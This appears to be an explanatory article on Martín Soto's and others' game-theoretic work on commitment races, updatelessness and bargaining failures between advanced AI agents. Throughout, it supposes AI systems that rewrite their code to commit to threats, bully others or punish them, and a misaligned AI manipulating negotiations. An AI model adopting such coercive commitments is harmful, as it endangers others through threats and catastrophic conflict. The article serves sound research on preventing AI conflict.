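# Martín Soto on commitment races and bargaining failures between advanced AI agents

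## What a commitment race is, and how Soto came to the problem

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing before the others do, so they all commit while they still know too little. An agent commits by taking a step that fixes its later action, whatever it learns afterwards. A general can commit his army to fight by burning the bridge behind it, and a computer program could commit itself by rewriting its own code. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. AI safety researchers took it up because advanced AI systems may one day bargain with each other over very large stakes, and a race to commit could leave them in conflicts that none of them wanted.

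Martín Soto, a logician trained in Barcelona, argued in 2024 that greater intelligence does not necessarily let advanced AI agents escape a commitment race. He was building on a 2019 argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, which starts from an old and simple game.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other. Each can keep going or swerve, each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does they crash. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) assign payoffs to this game in *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. A driver gets 0 for keeping going while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other keeps going, and −10 for a crash. If both swerve, each gets −ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. In each cell of the table, the first driver's payoff comes first.

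| | Second driver gives way | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver gives way | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| First driver goes straight | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither driver has a choice that is always best. Going straight has the higher payoff if the other driver swerves (0 rather than −ε), but swerving has the higher payoff if the other driver goes straight (−1 rather than −10). A player *best-responds* by choosing the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. In Chicken, both drivers best-respond in two outcomes, one where the first goes straight and the second swerves, and one where the roles are reversed. The payoffs alone don't determine which of the two will happen.

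A driver can settle the game by committing first. If the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain sight, the second can only swerve for −1 or crash for −10, and so swerves. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −10. A driver who would otherwise have swerved therefore gains one point by committing in time, but loses nine by committing after the other driver has.

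### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. By his account, people had been thinking about it since 2009.

His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, and he uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do. A consequentialist here is an agent that chooses only by expected consequences and gives no weight to how the present options came about. Suppose someone has deliberately arranged matters so that refusing a demand will be painful. Most people would hold that against the person making the demand. Kokotajlo's consequentialist ignores it and compares the pain of refusing with the price of complying. (He conceded that the definition was somewhat fuzzy.)

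Such an agent, he argued, is both a bully and a coward. It threatens others whenever it expects them to yield without retaliating, and it yields to credible threats itself. It does both because it considers only the future consequences of its actions. Concern for reputation usually restrains this behavior. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so invites a year of further demands. But reputation no longer restrains the agent when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough or when few others are watching.

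When two agents of this kind meet, whichever commits first has the advantage. In Chicken, the first driver to lose the steering wheel wins. An agent that can badly hurt another can extract concessions by binding itself to carry out the threat, unless the victim has already bound itself never to give in. When two agents divide a pie, the first to fix its demand leaves the other to choose between the remainder and nothing. Kokotajlo added that repeated dealings need not remove this advantage. He cited the folk theorem, a result in game theory that long-repeated games have many stable outcomes, including very lopsided ones sustained by the threat of punishment. Repetition alone therefore does not guarantee a fair outcome, though the theorem does not imply that anyone will seize a lopsided one.

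An agent commits "first" in Kokotajlo's sense if its commitment enters the other agent's reasoning while that agent is still free to adapt, regardless of which commitment came earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other along its own timeline, and at any point on that timeline a consequentialist adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far.

The version of Chicken that Macé and colleagues use shows how far this order can differ from clock time. One player, the predictor, moves first but can perfectly foresee how the other, Alice, will respond to either move. If Alice will swerve when she sees the predictor going straight, the predictor goes straight and Alice gets −1. If she will go straight whatever she sees, the predictor swerves to avoid the crash and Alice gets 0. Although Alice moves second, her policy comes first in the order that matters, because the predictor reacts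 to it before she acts.

A race with a winner and a loser may be unfair, but the outcome is catastrophic when agents commit without knowing of each other's commitments, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same time. Such ignorance could be common among agents that may make their commitments long before they first come into contact.

### Two ideas of fairness

Kokotajlo's own example involves no obvious aggression. Two AI systems think about game theory for a while, see the danger of bullies, and alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who tries to bully them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet many years later, they end up locked into all-out war.

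Both solutions are reasonable answers to how two parties should split the gains from a deal. The Nash solution picks the split that makes the product of the two parties' gains largest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than with no deal. The two splits are often nearly the same, and the trouble comes from the small difference between them.

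The following numbers are only an illustration, since Kokotajlo gave none. Suppose the first AI gets *x* and the second gets *y*. Both get 0 if they make no deal, and the best available deals lie on the curve *y* = 1 − *x*².

- Under the Nash rule the product to maximise is *x*(1 − *x*²), or *x* − *x*³. Its slope, 1 − 3*x*², is zero at *x* = 1/√3. The deal is therefore (0.577, 0.667).
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, each could get at most 1, so equal fractions mean equal amounts. Setting *x* = 1 − *x*² gives the deal (0.618, 0.618).

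Suppose the first AI holds to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second to the Nash rule. The first insists on 0.618, which leaves at most 0.618 for the second. The second insists on 0.667, which leaves at most 0.577 for the first. No point on or under the curve satisfies both. By its own rule, each AI is asking for its fair share and the other is asking for too much, so each carries out the punishment it committed to.

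The two AIs are not far apart. By accepting the other's rule, the first AI would give up 0.041 and the second 0.049, roughly seven per cent of what each was asking for. Because neither does, they lose the whole deal and fight as well. If each had adopted the other's rule, their demands would have been 0.577 and 0.618, which fit under the curve with room to spare. They clash only if each holds the rule that favours itself, but an agent choosing a rule in a hurry may well find that one more convincing.

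### Would anyone be so foolish?

Kokotajlo argued that even a capable AI might not avoid this problem by foreseeing it and choosing a better commitment, perhaps one with some tolerance for others' ideas of fairness. The AI has good reason to learn more and think longer before doing anything drastic, but it also has reason to commit at once, because others may already be learning about it and every commitment it makes will shape their behaviour. This second reason makes it commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, possibly before it is as wise as the people now worrying about the problem.

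He compared the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or to take the larger share and end the game. Both do well if they pass for a long time, but each does better by ending the game one turn before the other would, and the same reasoning then applies to the turn before that. In a commitment race, the growing pot corresponds to the agents' knowledge of the world and of each other, which increases as they wait.

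Another objection appeals to experience. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, so why expect worse from machines? Kokotajlo offered several reasons:

- People find it hard to bind themselves. Lifelong vows of revenge mostly belong to fiction. An AI could adopt a strategy such as "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the first offence and punishing for ever after, simply by altering its code.
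- An AI's commitments could be easier for others to believe.
- Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human being, and so have less reason to hold back from threats.
- Reputation may restrain them less. A threat may be so devastating that the victim cannot afford to think about its reputation, and an AI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would take advantage of a show of weakness.

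He also pointed out that people do fight ruinous conflicts, particularly where no authority governs them, and that AI systems ought to be better than people at avoiding such conflicts.

The first two reasons are the strongest, but an agent that can bind itself to a threat can also bind itself to a promise, and believable promises make many agreements possible. The two reasons do establish that a commitment made too early would be harder to undo. The point about reputation is more speculative because it depends on how many powerful AI systems there will be and what they believe about each other, and in 2019 nobody had evidence on either.

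Kokotajlo presented these claims as tentative, heading the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". He wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one, and that he saw disastrous commitments as a possibility rather than the default outcome, but one with high enough stakes to deserve much more thought. One objection was that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept so many other silly arguments that it could hurt nobody. He replied that one may hope so but should not count on it. He grew more confident over time, and in a note added in September 2020 he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. His case rests on reasoning about idealised agents, and the post contains no experiment or formal model. How closely a real AI system would resemble Kokotajlo's consequentialist is a separate question.

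### Updatelessness

Soto later took up the part of the argument that concerns a particular way of making decisions. The usual introduction to this way of deciding is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. In Soto's version, someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you choose whether to pay $100, and you get nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether you would have paid on heads, and if so gives you $1,000.

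Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks pointless, because the agent loses $100 and the $1,000 was only available on tails. But before the toss, committing to pay is worth $450 on average, since the agent loses $100 half the time and gains $1,000 half the time. An agent that will refuse on heads gets nothing either way. Even with an imperfect predictor, an agent that pays does better on average with these sums, as long as the prediction is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

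An *updateful* agent chooses based on what it now knows. When it sees heads, it keeps its money, even though a minute earlier it would gladly have committed to paying. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, the probabilities it assigned before it learned the result. It pays when it sees heads, even without an earlier commitment. It knows how the coin landed, but that knowledge does not change which policy it judges best.

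Alice is in much the same position against the predictor in Chicken. An updateful Alice swerves when she sees the predictor go straight, and the predictor goes straight because it expects this. If Alice is updateless, she would go straight anyway, so she never faces a predictor that has gone straight. Being known to be updateless gives her the same benefit as throwing out the steering wheel.

Kokotajlo therefore compared going updateless to making many commitments at once, and thought agents had a strong incentive to do it as early as possible. He credited the decision theorists Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Wei Dai with describing this form of the race before him. An agent with unlimited reasoning power could perhaps go updateless safely, since it would already have considered every relevant possibility. Real agents have to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what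 other agents will do, before they fix their policy. Kokotajlo recalled in the comment thread under *Open-minded updatelessness* that he wrote the 2019 post after conversations with Demski in which he realised that going updateless did not solve the problem, because agents can form hypotheses only gradually.

Kokotajlo thought the pressure would be worst in *acausal* bargaining, where agents never communicate and each acts on its predictions of how the others reason. An agent cannot bluff in this setting because the others can predict its reasoning, so it has a constant incentive to commit before thinking any further. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. By 2019 he was glad that he had had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

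### Soto's route to the problem

Soto came to commitment races through the mathematics of updatelessness. *Martín Soto CV* describes a summer research fellowship in 2023 with Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, during which they developed algorithms for *logically* updateless decision-making. Logical updatelessness extends the idea from coin tosses to facts that an agent could work out by thinking, such as a distant digit of pi. In October 2023 he became a research fellow at CLR, where he built mathematical models of possible interactions among many AI systems in use and studied how to prevent damaging conflicts involving AI. By then he had already commented on the draft of the post by Macé and colleagues. He later worked with the AI researcher Owain Evans on self-awareness in AI systems. By April 2025, when SCAI (2025), the Singapore Conference on AI, listed him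 as a contributor, he was a technical advisor on safety protocols at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Soto has written about commitment races in several texts. The main one is *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, which he published on the forum LessWrong on 8 February 2024 and defended and refined in comment threads over the rest of that month. He wrote it to argue against a claim he kept hearing in discussions of conflict among AI systems, that one problem or another will disappear because superintelligent agents will simply be updateless. In his view, commitment races arise from a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the advantage of acting in a way that others cannot exploit. His latest known writing related to the subject, *The need for multi-agent experiments* (1 August 2024), discusses what researchers could usefully do about conflict between AI systems.

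## How an agent is drawn into committing too early

Soto's February 2024 post explains why an agent might commit early. An agent that lets its actions depend on information can adapt them to the facts, but others can use that dependence to steer it. Merely thinking about the other players or the game's incentives produces information that others can use this way. So an agent may judge, from its early beliefs, that it should commit before thinking further.

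### What an agent gains and loses by learning

Soto's example for the first step is the trillionth digit of pi. Take the coin game from the previous section, in which an agent that would pay $100 on heads receives $1,000 on tails, and let the digit replace the coin. Even stands for heads and odd for tails. The digit has only one true value, but an agent that hasn't computed it can do no better than give each parity a probability of one half. (The predictor could show that it hadn't picked a convenient digit by asking the agent for a random position before explaining the game.)

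Given those beliefs, the agent wants to be the kind that pays, just as it did before the coin toss. If it first computes the digit, finds that it is even, and acts on that, it refuses to pay and keeps its $100. But a predictor working out what this agent does when the digit is even will foresee the refusal, so the agent would have received nothing if the digit had been odd. An agent that expects to play this game therefore has a reason not to learn the digit, or at least not to act on it.

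The agent also has reasons to learn the digit. Knowing it might help the agent understand some piece of mathematics, which might in turn help in situations the agent can't foresee. Theorems in decision theory on the value of information show that, in many circumstances, an agent should expect to do better by learning before it acts. But those theorems usually leave out the possibility that somebody else may behave differently because the agent is going to learn.

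The agent could sometimes have both benefits. If it knew that the digit would only be useful on a television quiz, it could plan to compute the digit on the show, answer, and then forget it. If it knew that the only danger was this one game with the predictor, it could commit to paying in that game and use the digit freely everywhere else. Soto granted both points, but argued that an agent usually doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will matter in them, and that it faces the same choice for every fact it has yet to learn.

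### How others use what an agent learns

In Chicken, a careful driver who goes straight only if the other driver swerves will never crash but, like the updateful Alice, encourages the other to go straight. According to Soto, an agent that lets its move depend on the other's move gives the other power over what it does. He called the advantage it loses *strategicness*, which an agent keeps when its action does not depend on information that others could exploit.

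The third step extends this from watching to thinking. An agent that guesses what its counterpart will do is running a very rough simulation of it. Even a quick look at the payoffs suggests that the counterpart would gain by committing to go straight. If the agent would swerve after concluding this, a counterpart that can predict its reasoning can count on the swerve, just as if the agent had looked out of the window. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a list of open problems in the field, likewise notes that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which pieces of reasoning depend on one another.

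One commenter doubted that updateless agents could race at all, because although they need time to calculate a decision, they are only discovering what their algorithm was always going to produce, so neither decides first. Soto agreed that each output is a settled mathematical fact. But the agents don't know those facts while they are still reasoning, and their beliefs in the meantime drive the race. An agent has no reason to hurry if it thinks its counterpart's choice is independent of its own. But if it expects the counterpart to simulate it, even badly, it may think that its own aggression makes the counterpart more likely to yield. It may apply the same thought to its reasoning, and decide not to simulate the counterpart in case the counterpart notices and turns aggressive.

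The argument therefore only works if agents can predict each other better than chance. Another commenter objected that an agent can make itself very hard to predict, for instance by letting a random number or some obscure detail of its own history determine its choice at the last moment. That would protect an agent that wants to keep thinking, but an agent that wants to win by committing has a reason to stay predictable, because a commitment only deters a counterpart that can see or foresee it.

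### A race to know less

In the fourth step, Soto imagines a player with only vague opinions about its opponent. The player realises that thinking more might teach it something it would rather not know, so it immediately commits to aggression and hopes the other player will notice and back down. This player is being updateless because it chooses not to improve its prior before committing.

Abram Demski described where this leads in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a post older than Kokotajlo's. He considered a meeting between two agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), the formal version of updateless choice. Each tries to settle its policy before the other does. Each would also like to know how the other will respond, but it has to examine the other without updating on what it finds. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision" and compared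 it to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. The agents also have to choose a whole policy instead of a single action, and do it quickly and simply enough that others can take it into account.

Soto's quotation leaves out Demski's qualification that a UDT agent wants the *option* of moving first. An agent can decide early to decide later, so moving first need not mean doing anything rash.

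Whether the agent uses that option depends on its early beliefs, and Demski had little confidence in those. Logical induction, which he considered the best theory of beliefs about facts one hasn't yet computed, gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs formed after only a little thought. To be safe, the agent would at least need early beliefs that reflect how poor they are, and nobody had shown how to ensure that.

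### The race in numbers

Soto gave no figures, so the calculation below illustrates his argument with the Chicken payoffs from Macé and colleagues, in which a player loses 1 by yielding and 10 in a crash.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *p* that its counterpart will go straight no matter what, and that otherwise the counterpart will yield to a commitment. If the agent commits, it gets −10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of −10*p*. If it stays responsive, it gets −1, because the counterpart foresees that the agent will yield and goes straight.

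| Probability *p* that the counterpart goes straight regardless | Commit now | Stay responsive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.20 | −2 | −1 |

Committing looks better than staying responsive whenever *p* is below 0.1. If two agents meet and each puts *p* at 0.05, each expects −0.5 from committing and −1 from staying responsive, so both commit and each gets −10.

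The threshold of 0.1 is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash. If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, an agent would commit only when it put *p* below 0.001. Worse conflicts therefore make early commitment less attractive, but only to an agent whose estimate of *p* is reasonably accurate.

An agent that expects others to predict it well will prefer not to check whether its counterpart has already committed. Suppose it could check, then swerve if the counterpart has committed and commit itself if not. If nobody anticipated the check, this would be worth −*p*, or −0.05, far better than the −0.5 from committing blindly. But a flexible counterpart that anticipates the check will commit first, and then the agent gets −1. If a flexible counterpart anticipates the check with probability *q*, checking is worth −*p* − (1 − *p*)*q*. With *p* at 0.05, this is worse than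 committing blindly once *q* is above about 0.47.

Both agents are badly wrong about *p*, since each faces a counterpart that is certain to go straight. Either could correct the mistake by noticing that the other is probably reasoning the same way. But to notice this, the agent would have to think about its counterpart, which looks harmful to it. Soto used the term *trapped prior* for an early belief that an agent never revises because the belief makes further thinking look harmful.

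This is the weakest step in the argument. The thought that would save both agents is short, and an agent able to do the calculation has probably already had it. For the race to start, the agents must know enough game theory to see the advantage of committing, but believe that their counterparts are slower or milder than they are. Such beliefs are possible, but we can't tell from the argument alone how common they would be.

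### Learning first and choosing afterwards

Soto argued that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises with that decision. Others can exploit the decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. In Chicken, a driver who learns that the other driver's steering wheel is gone saves nine points by using this knowledge. Unless she decided beforehand to ignore it, she will use it, and the other driver can predict that.

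A more sophisticated decision theory doesn't remove the choice either. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a computation that others may also be running or predicting, and picks the output with the best results. To do this, the agent needs beliefs about how its computation affects everyone else's, and it has to hold those beliefs at some particular moment. Soto argued that if those beliefs favor committing without further thought, an FDT agent falls into a race as easily as any other agent that doesn't know everything. He added that nobody knows how to construct such beliefs, and that he suspected they are troublingly subjective.

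*Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 technical report by Soto, Demski and Alex Appel, came out of an attempt to build learning into the decision theory from the start, using logical induction. By Soto's account, the work only made the trade-off look more fundamental and left open what exactly to update on. He also mentioned unpublished results by a researcher who goes by Diffractor, in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. Those results assume that the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn, which is in doubt in a commitment race.

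### Updating on computations only

One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on everything it works out by thinking but stays updateless about what it observes. It would never have a reason to avoid clear thought, so commitment races ought to end reasonably. It would still pay in the coin game and cooperate in the more ordinary cases where someone has predicted its behaviour. It would lose in games like the one with the digit of pi, but the commenter couldn't see why those would be common. If one did come up, the agent might still make a specific commitment, for example by building another agent to play on its behalf. The commenter knew that this compromise gives up some value, but thought that was acceptable to avoid the mess that comes from being updateless about logic.

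Demski had leaned the same way. He thought updatelessness still made sense for uncertainty about the world and didn't seem to make sense for uncertainty about logic, though he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

Soto doubted that one can draw a sharp line between facts learned by computing and facts learned by observing, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued against a clean division between truths of meaning and truths of experience. The commenter answered that the line is clear enough once the agent's observation channel is specified, and Soto was willing to set the matter aside. He cared more about a second objection, that even if every agent drew the same line, some might not give up the advantage of ignoring what they could compute. He would give it up himself if he were sure that all the others would. He thought it conceivable that superintelligent agents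 would all settle on this rule, but not very likely, since they might start from different priors and commit before their beliefs had converged.

The commenter then asked why a few agents of that kind would be a problem, and whether being updateless about logic helps in any realistic bargaining case. Soto put off answering until they could talk in person.

With the Chicken payoffs, the compromise looks better than Soto allowed. An agent that follows it swerves whenever it can work out that its counterpart has committed, and so loses 1, where an agent that also committed would lose 10. It gets this protection without anyone else's cooperation, but it can't stop others from taking advantage of it, or stop two agents who reject the rule from crashing into each other. Soto's second objection is a good reason to doubt that the compromise would end commitment races, but a weaker reason for any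 single agent to refuse it.

### Shielding an agent from harmful information

Another commenter wanted software that no information could harm. It would act on a fact when doing so helps, and otherwise act as if it didn't know the fact. It could mark a fact as one to ignore in a given situation, or it could think in a sandbox, a sealed-off program that returns only conclusions that are both true and useful. The commenter argued that knowing more should never hurt such a system, because at worst it can do what it would have done in ignorance. If it ever calculates that learning something would leave it worse off, it has found a situation it would handle badly and can repair its plan for that situation.

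The commenter also said how such a system should play Chicken. It would first propose a fair lottery over who goes straight. If it found that its counterpart had already committed to going straight, it would go straight too, just often enough to leave the counterpart worse off on average than the lottery would have. With the payoffs used here, the lottery is worth −0.5 to each driver, and a committed driver gets −10 whenever the other refuses to swerve, so refusing slightly more than one time in twenty is enough. At that rate, the shielded agent does worse against a committed driver than if it always swerved, averaging about −1.45 instead of −1.

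Soto regarded the marks and the sandboxes as versions of "learn first, choose afterwards", with the same flaw. Something has to decide which facts to hold back, and it either considers those facts or it doesn't. If the sandbox runs a copy of the agent's own reasoning, the harmful fact may already have caused harm inside the sandbox, whatever the copy reports. He accepted that a shield might work for particular starting beliefs, perhaps including ours. To work for all starting beliefs, it would need complete updatelessness, which means fixing a plan now and never revising it.

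Soto shared some of the commenter's intuition about Chicken, but asked why an agent would go straight after learning that the other driver was committed, unless it valued fairness for its own sake. The threat to go straight might not deter the other driver either, since a driver with a different idea of fairness might retaliate.

Another problem with the promise that knowledge can never hurt is that it only guarantees the agent a result no worse than the plan it would have followed in ignorance. That plan may be the dangerous one. In the calculation above, the agent commits because of what it believed before it thought, so falling back on that plan leads to −10.

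### Does an updateless agent fear information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who helped develop functional decision theory, objected in a comment under Soto's post to the idea of an agent that is afraid to learn. He wrote that a rational agent should never end up in that position unless another agent goes out of its way to punish it for having learned something, and itself loses by doing so. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. This protects it from being harmed by information, so it never needs to stay ignorant.

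Soto agreed, and conceded that calling the agent "scared" was perhaps an unfair caricature. An updateless agent can follow a plan such as "press the red button if the light is red and the blue button if it is blue". It can learn anything it likes, but it must decide in advance which information may affect which action. Letting an action depend on more information lets the agent best-respond in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. Where to strike this balance depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will strike it differently and may clash.

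Under this restatement, neither driver has to stop thinking in order to commit. Each can study the other closely, learn that the other has committed too, and still go straight because its plan doesn't let that discovery affect its steering. The harm comes from what the agent didn't know when it chose its plan.

Choosing a plan well is also harder than it sounds. Soto built a small formal model in which a commitment is a list of facts that the agent will not act on. Three facts allow eight such lists, from ignoring nothing to ignoring everything. The lists can't all be ranked by how updateless they are, since an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second. A real agent faces endlessly many facts, including some it has never conceived of. When it thinks about what a commitment would lead to, it already learns some of what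 it might have wanted to ignore.

### How far Soto took the claim

Soto wrote that it is unclear how common the beliefs that set off a race are, and that the problem is smaller if they are rare. Agents may well notice that most strategic thinking is safe, expect others to notice it too, and feel no urge to commit early. In the comments he put a high probability on almost all deliberation being mostly safe, because of the habits of thought and values that agents happen to have. He also thought complete updatelessness was very unlikely in real agents, which he saw as collections of heuristics without a single fixed prior. He still worried that an agent might notice very early on that it could be in a race, while its beliefs about important matters are still arbitrarily strange.

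## Would more intelligent agents avoid the trap?

Yudkowsky expects that more intelligent agents would avoid the trap. In a comment under Kokotajlo's 2019 post, he wrote that commitment races only occur between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He thinks a sensible agent has a simple way to make such commitments worthless.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

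Two players can divide $10 if they agree, and otherwise get nothing. One demands $6 and threatens to walk away if it gets less. The other thinks $5 each is fair. Yudkowsky would accept this demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, because 5/6 of $6 is $5, so the first player would have done better to ask for $5. For a demand of *d* dollars, the probability of accepting has to stay just below 5/*d*.

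| Demand | Highest chance of giving in | Demander's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 0.83 | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 0.71 | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 0.56 | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the response depends only on the size of the demand. Against a demand of $6, though, the rule earns an average of $3.33, while always giving in would earn $4. An agent gains from the rule only if the rule discourages such demands.

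Yudkowsky's rule also limits the losses from small disagreements. In Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems with different ideas of bullying, using the numbers from the first section, one demanded 0.618 where the other thought 0.577 was fair. If the second system followed the rule instead of declaring war, it would accept the demand about 93 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky also drew confidence from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. He never believed that two perfectly rational superintelligences who knew all about each other would have to betray each other, so he looked for an alternative and developed a new decision theory. He recommended the same suspicion towards any story in which the first agent to move in logical time gets $9, especially if that agent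 has less computing power. But later in the thread he agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

### Whose idea of fairness?

Soto replied in February 2024 that Yudkowsky's rule is attractive if you assume the other player will adapt to you. But by the same argument, the other player can try to make you adapt to it. It can check which split you consider fair and punish you in proportion to how far that split is from the one it considers fair. If you best-respond to this policy, you end up adopting its idea of fairness.

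The table above shows some of this pressure. Against a player that will never move from $6, an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule averages $3.33, but it could get $4 by accepting that $6 is fair. The stubborn player loses almost nothing, since it averages just under $5 and a fair demand would have brought exactly $5. If it thinks one opponent in ten will yield, demanding $6 is worth about $5.10, which gives it a reason to be stubborn. Other agents could cancel that gain by refusing more often, but they would then lose more deals themselves.

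Soto thought the choice depends on how sophisticated you expect the other player to be. You try to shape its incentives if you think it reasons one level below you, and adapt to the incentives it has set if you think it reasons one level above you.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to out-think them. He denied that superintelligences would each pick a level of sophistication, with the higher level taking $9. If an opponent is stupid enough to play this game of levels anyway, he argued, a smart agent will refuse every offer below $9, and no level the opponent can choose will change that.

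Soto agreed that the game of levels was only an illustration and that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's policy. He also found it conceivable that most superintelligences would do something close enough to it, but he wanted to know why that was likely. He argued that the principle of never rewarding attempts to out-think you is itself a notion of fairness, one level up from how to divide the money, and that someone has to explain why most superintelligences would come to share it. He asked Yudkowsky to compare a young superintelligence that believes most others are simulating it and will best-respond to whatever it does. Such an agent wants to be stubborn, and Soto pointed out that if two stubborn agents lose a deal, both are worse off.

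Yudkowsky has shown that an agent can make an unfair demand unprofitable without committing first. This prevents the demand only if the demander foresees the refusal and responds to it, and if the two agents have roughly similar ideas of what is fair. Soto has shown that Yudkowsky's rule guarantees neither condition. He hasn't shown that stubborn agents would be common, and he doesn't estimate how likely his young superintelligence is. But Yudkowsky made the larger claim, that capable agents in general will behave well, and he gave little support for it beyond his conviction that they would find a way.

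### Would capable agents reason alike?

Six months earlier, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), CLR researcher Anthony DiGiovanni had examined the "Fair Policy" of committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argued that even if everyone who wants a fair split has the same split in mind, this policy solves the problem only if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours, or if virtually every agent powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining also adopts the Fair Policy.

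Soto objects to the first assumption because the situation is symmetric. You don't choose your policy in response to other agents' policies because you don't want them to exploit you, and he asks why you should be confident that they won't reason the same way.

The second assumption requires agents to settle on the same way of bargaining before they have communicated. DiGiovanni thought it reasonable to expect very capable agents to converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem. But in bargaining, the best method depends on whom you bargain with, and agents that have dealt with different counterparts may learn different lessons. Even two agents with the same decision theory could model a situation differently or notice different evidence. Agents may also have to make their first high-stakes commitments before they are very capable.

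Soto thinks the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide here because both players agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual betrayal and only need a way to get there. In Chicken, they disagree about which good outcome to aim for. A comment by DiGiovanni under Kokotajlo's post adds that even in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could insist on a deal, settled by a biased coin, that is barely better for the other player than mutual betrayal. Well-informed people have long disagreed about what it means to "win" in decision theory, and Soto takes this as evidence that superintelligences might not converge either.

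Yudkowsky had also proposed a procedure for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. If the other side refuses your fair offer, you make further offers that lower both payoffs, yours by slightly more than theirs, such as 100 each, then 98 for you and 99 for them, then 96 and 98. They do the same, and you meet at a deal that wastes a little but avoids a fight. Neither side gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni agreed that this works if both sides take part, but imagined a misaligned AI, Clippy, that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down. Clippy stays out of the procedure because it reasons that joining would give Friendly less to fear from conflict, and Friendly would then demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have done under different beliefs, which is hard.

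DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because hawkish demands are riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. His objection was to the usual arguments for optimism, which he considers overconfident.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) makes a more specific case for optimism about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It starts from the claim that agents are under no real time pressure. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side and sees its commitment, but it can postpone the simulation and think for as long as it likes. Each side therefore makes a careful, moderate commitment before simulating the other.

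The post illustrates this with two sides dividing a pie. If each commits to taking 49 per cent, nothing is destroyed. If each commits to taking 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other has above 49, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both shares drop to 49, then 48, then 47.5, and eventually settle at 47. The second penalty is necessary because without it a side could demand 70 per cent at no risk, since the other side would at worst trim it to 49.

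Under the same rules, if both sides demand *d* per cent of the pie, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* per cent. If both demand 55 per cent, each gets 35 per cent, and if both demand two thirds, each gets nothing. So the scheme keeps a small overlap from becoming a disaster, as long as both sides guess well what the other will consider reasonable, which the post simply assumes superintelligences will do.

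On 13 April the author gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working, worried that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately before it had committed. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose some agents have turned themselves into "rocks with an ultimatum", which make a demand and respond to nothing. An agent following the plan could make an exception and yield to any rock that committed before learning of the exception. This would save the agent from ruinous fights, and it can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes those who already knew about it when they committed. But if sophisticated agents all make this exception, the naive agent that committed without thinking wins, and the race may resume.

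Yudkowsky had found this outcome, in which the simpler mind beats the cleverer one, suspicious. A commenter defended his view, arguing that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, and that if unfair agents often disguise themselves as rocks, others will learn to suspect every rock. The author thought this might be the better account, since even a simple mind may be able to predict parts of a complex one, but was less sure than before that races end fairly. The revised claim, that the scheme contains small overlaps, is much weaker than the title.

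### Does bargaining get easier with intelligence?

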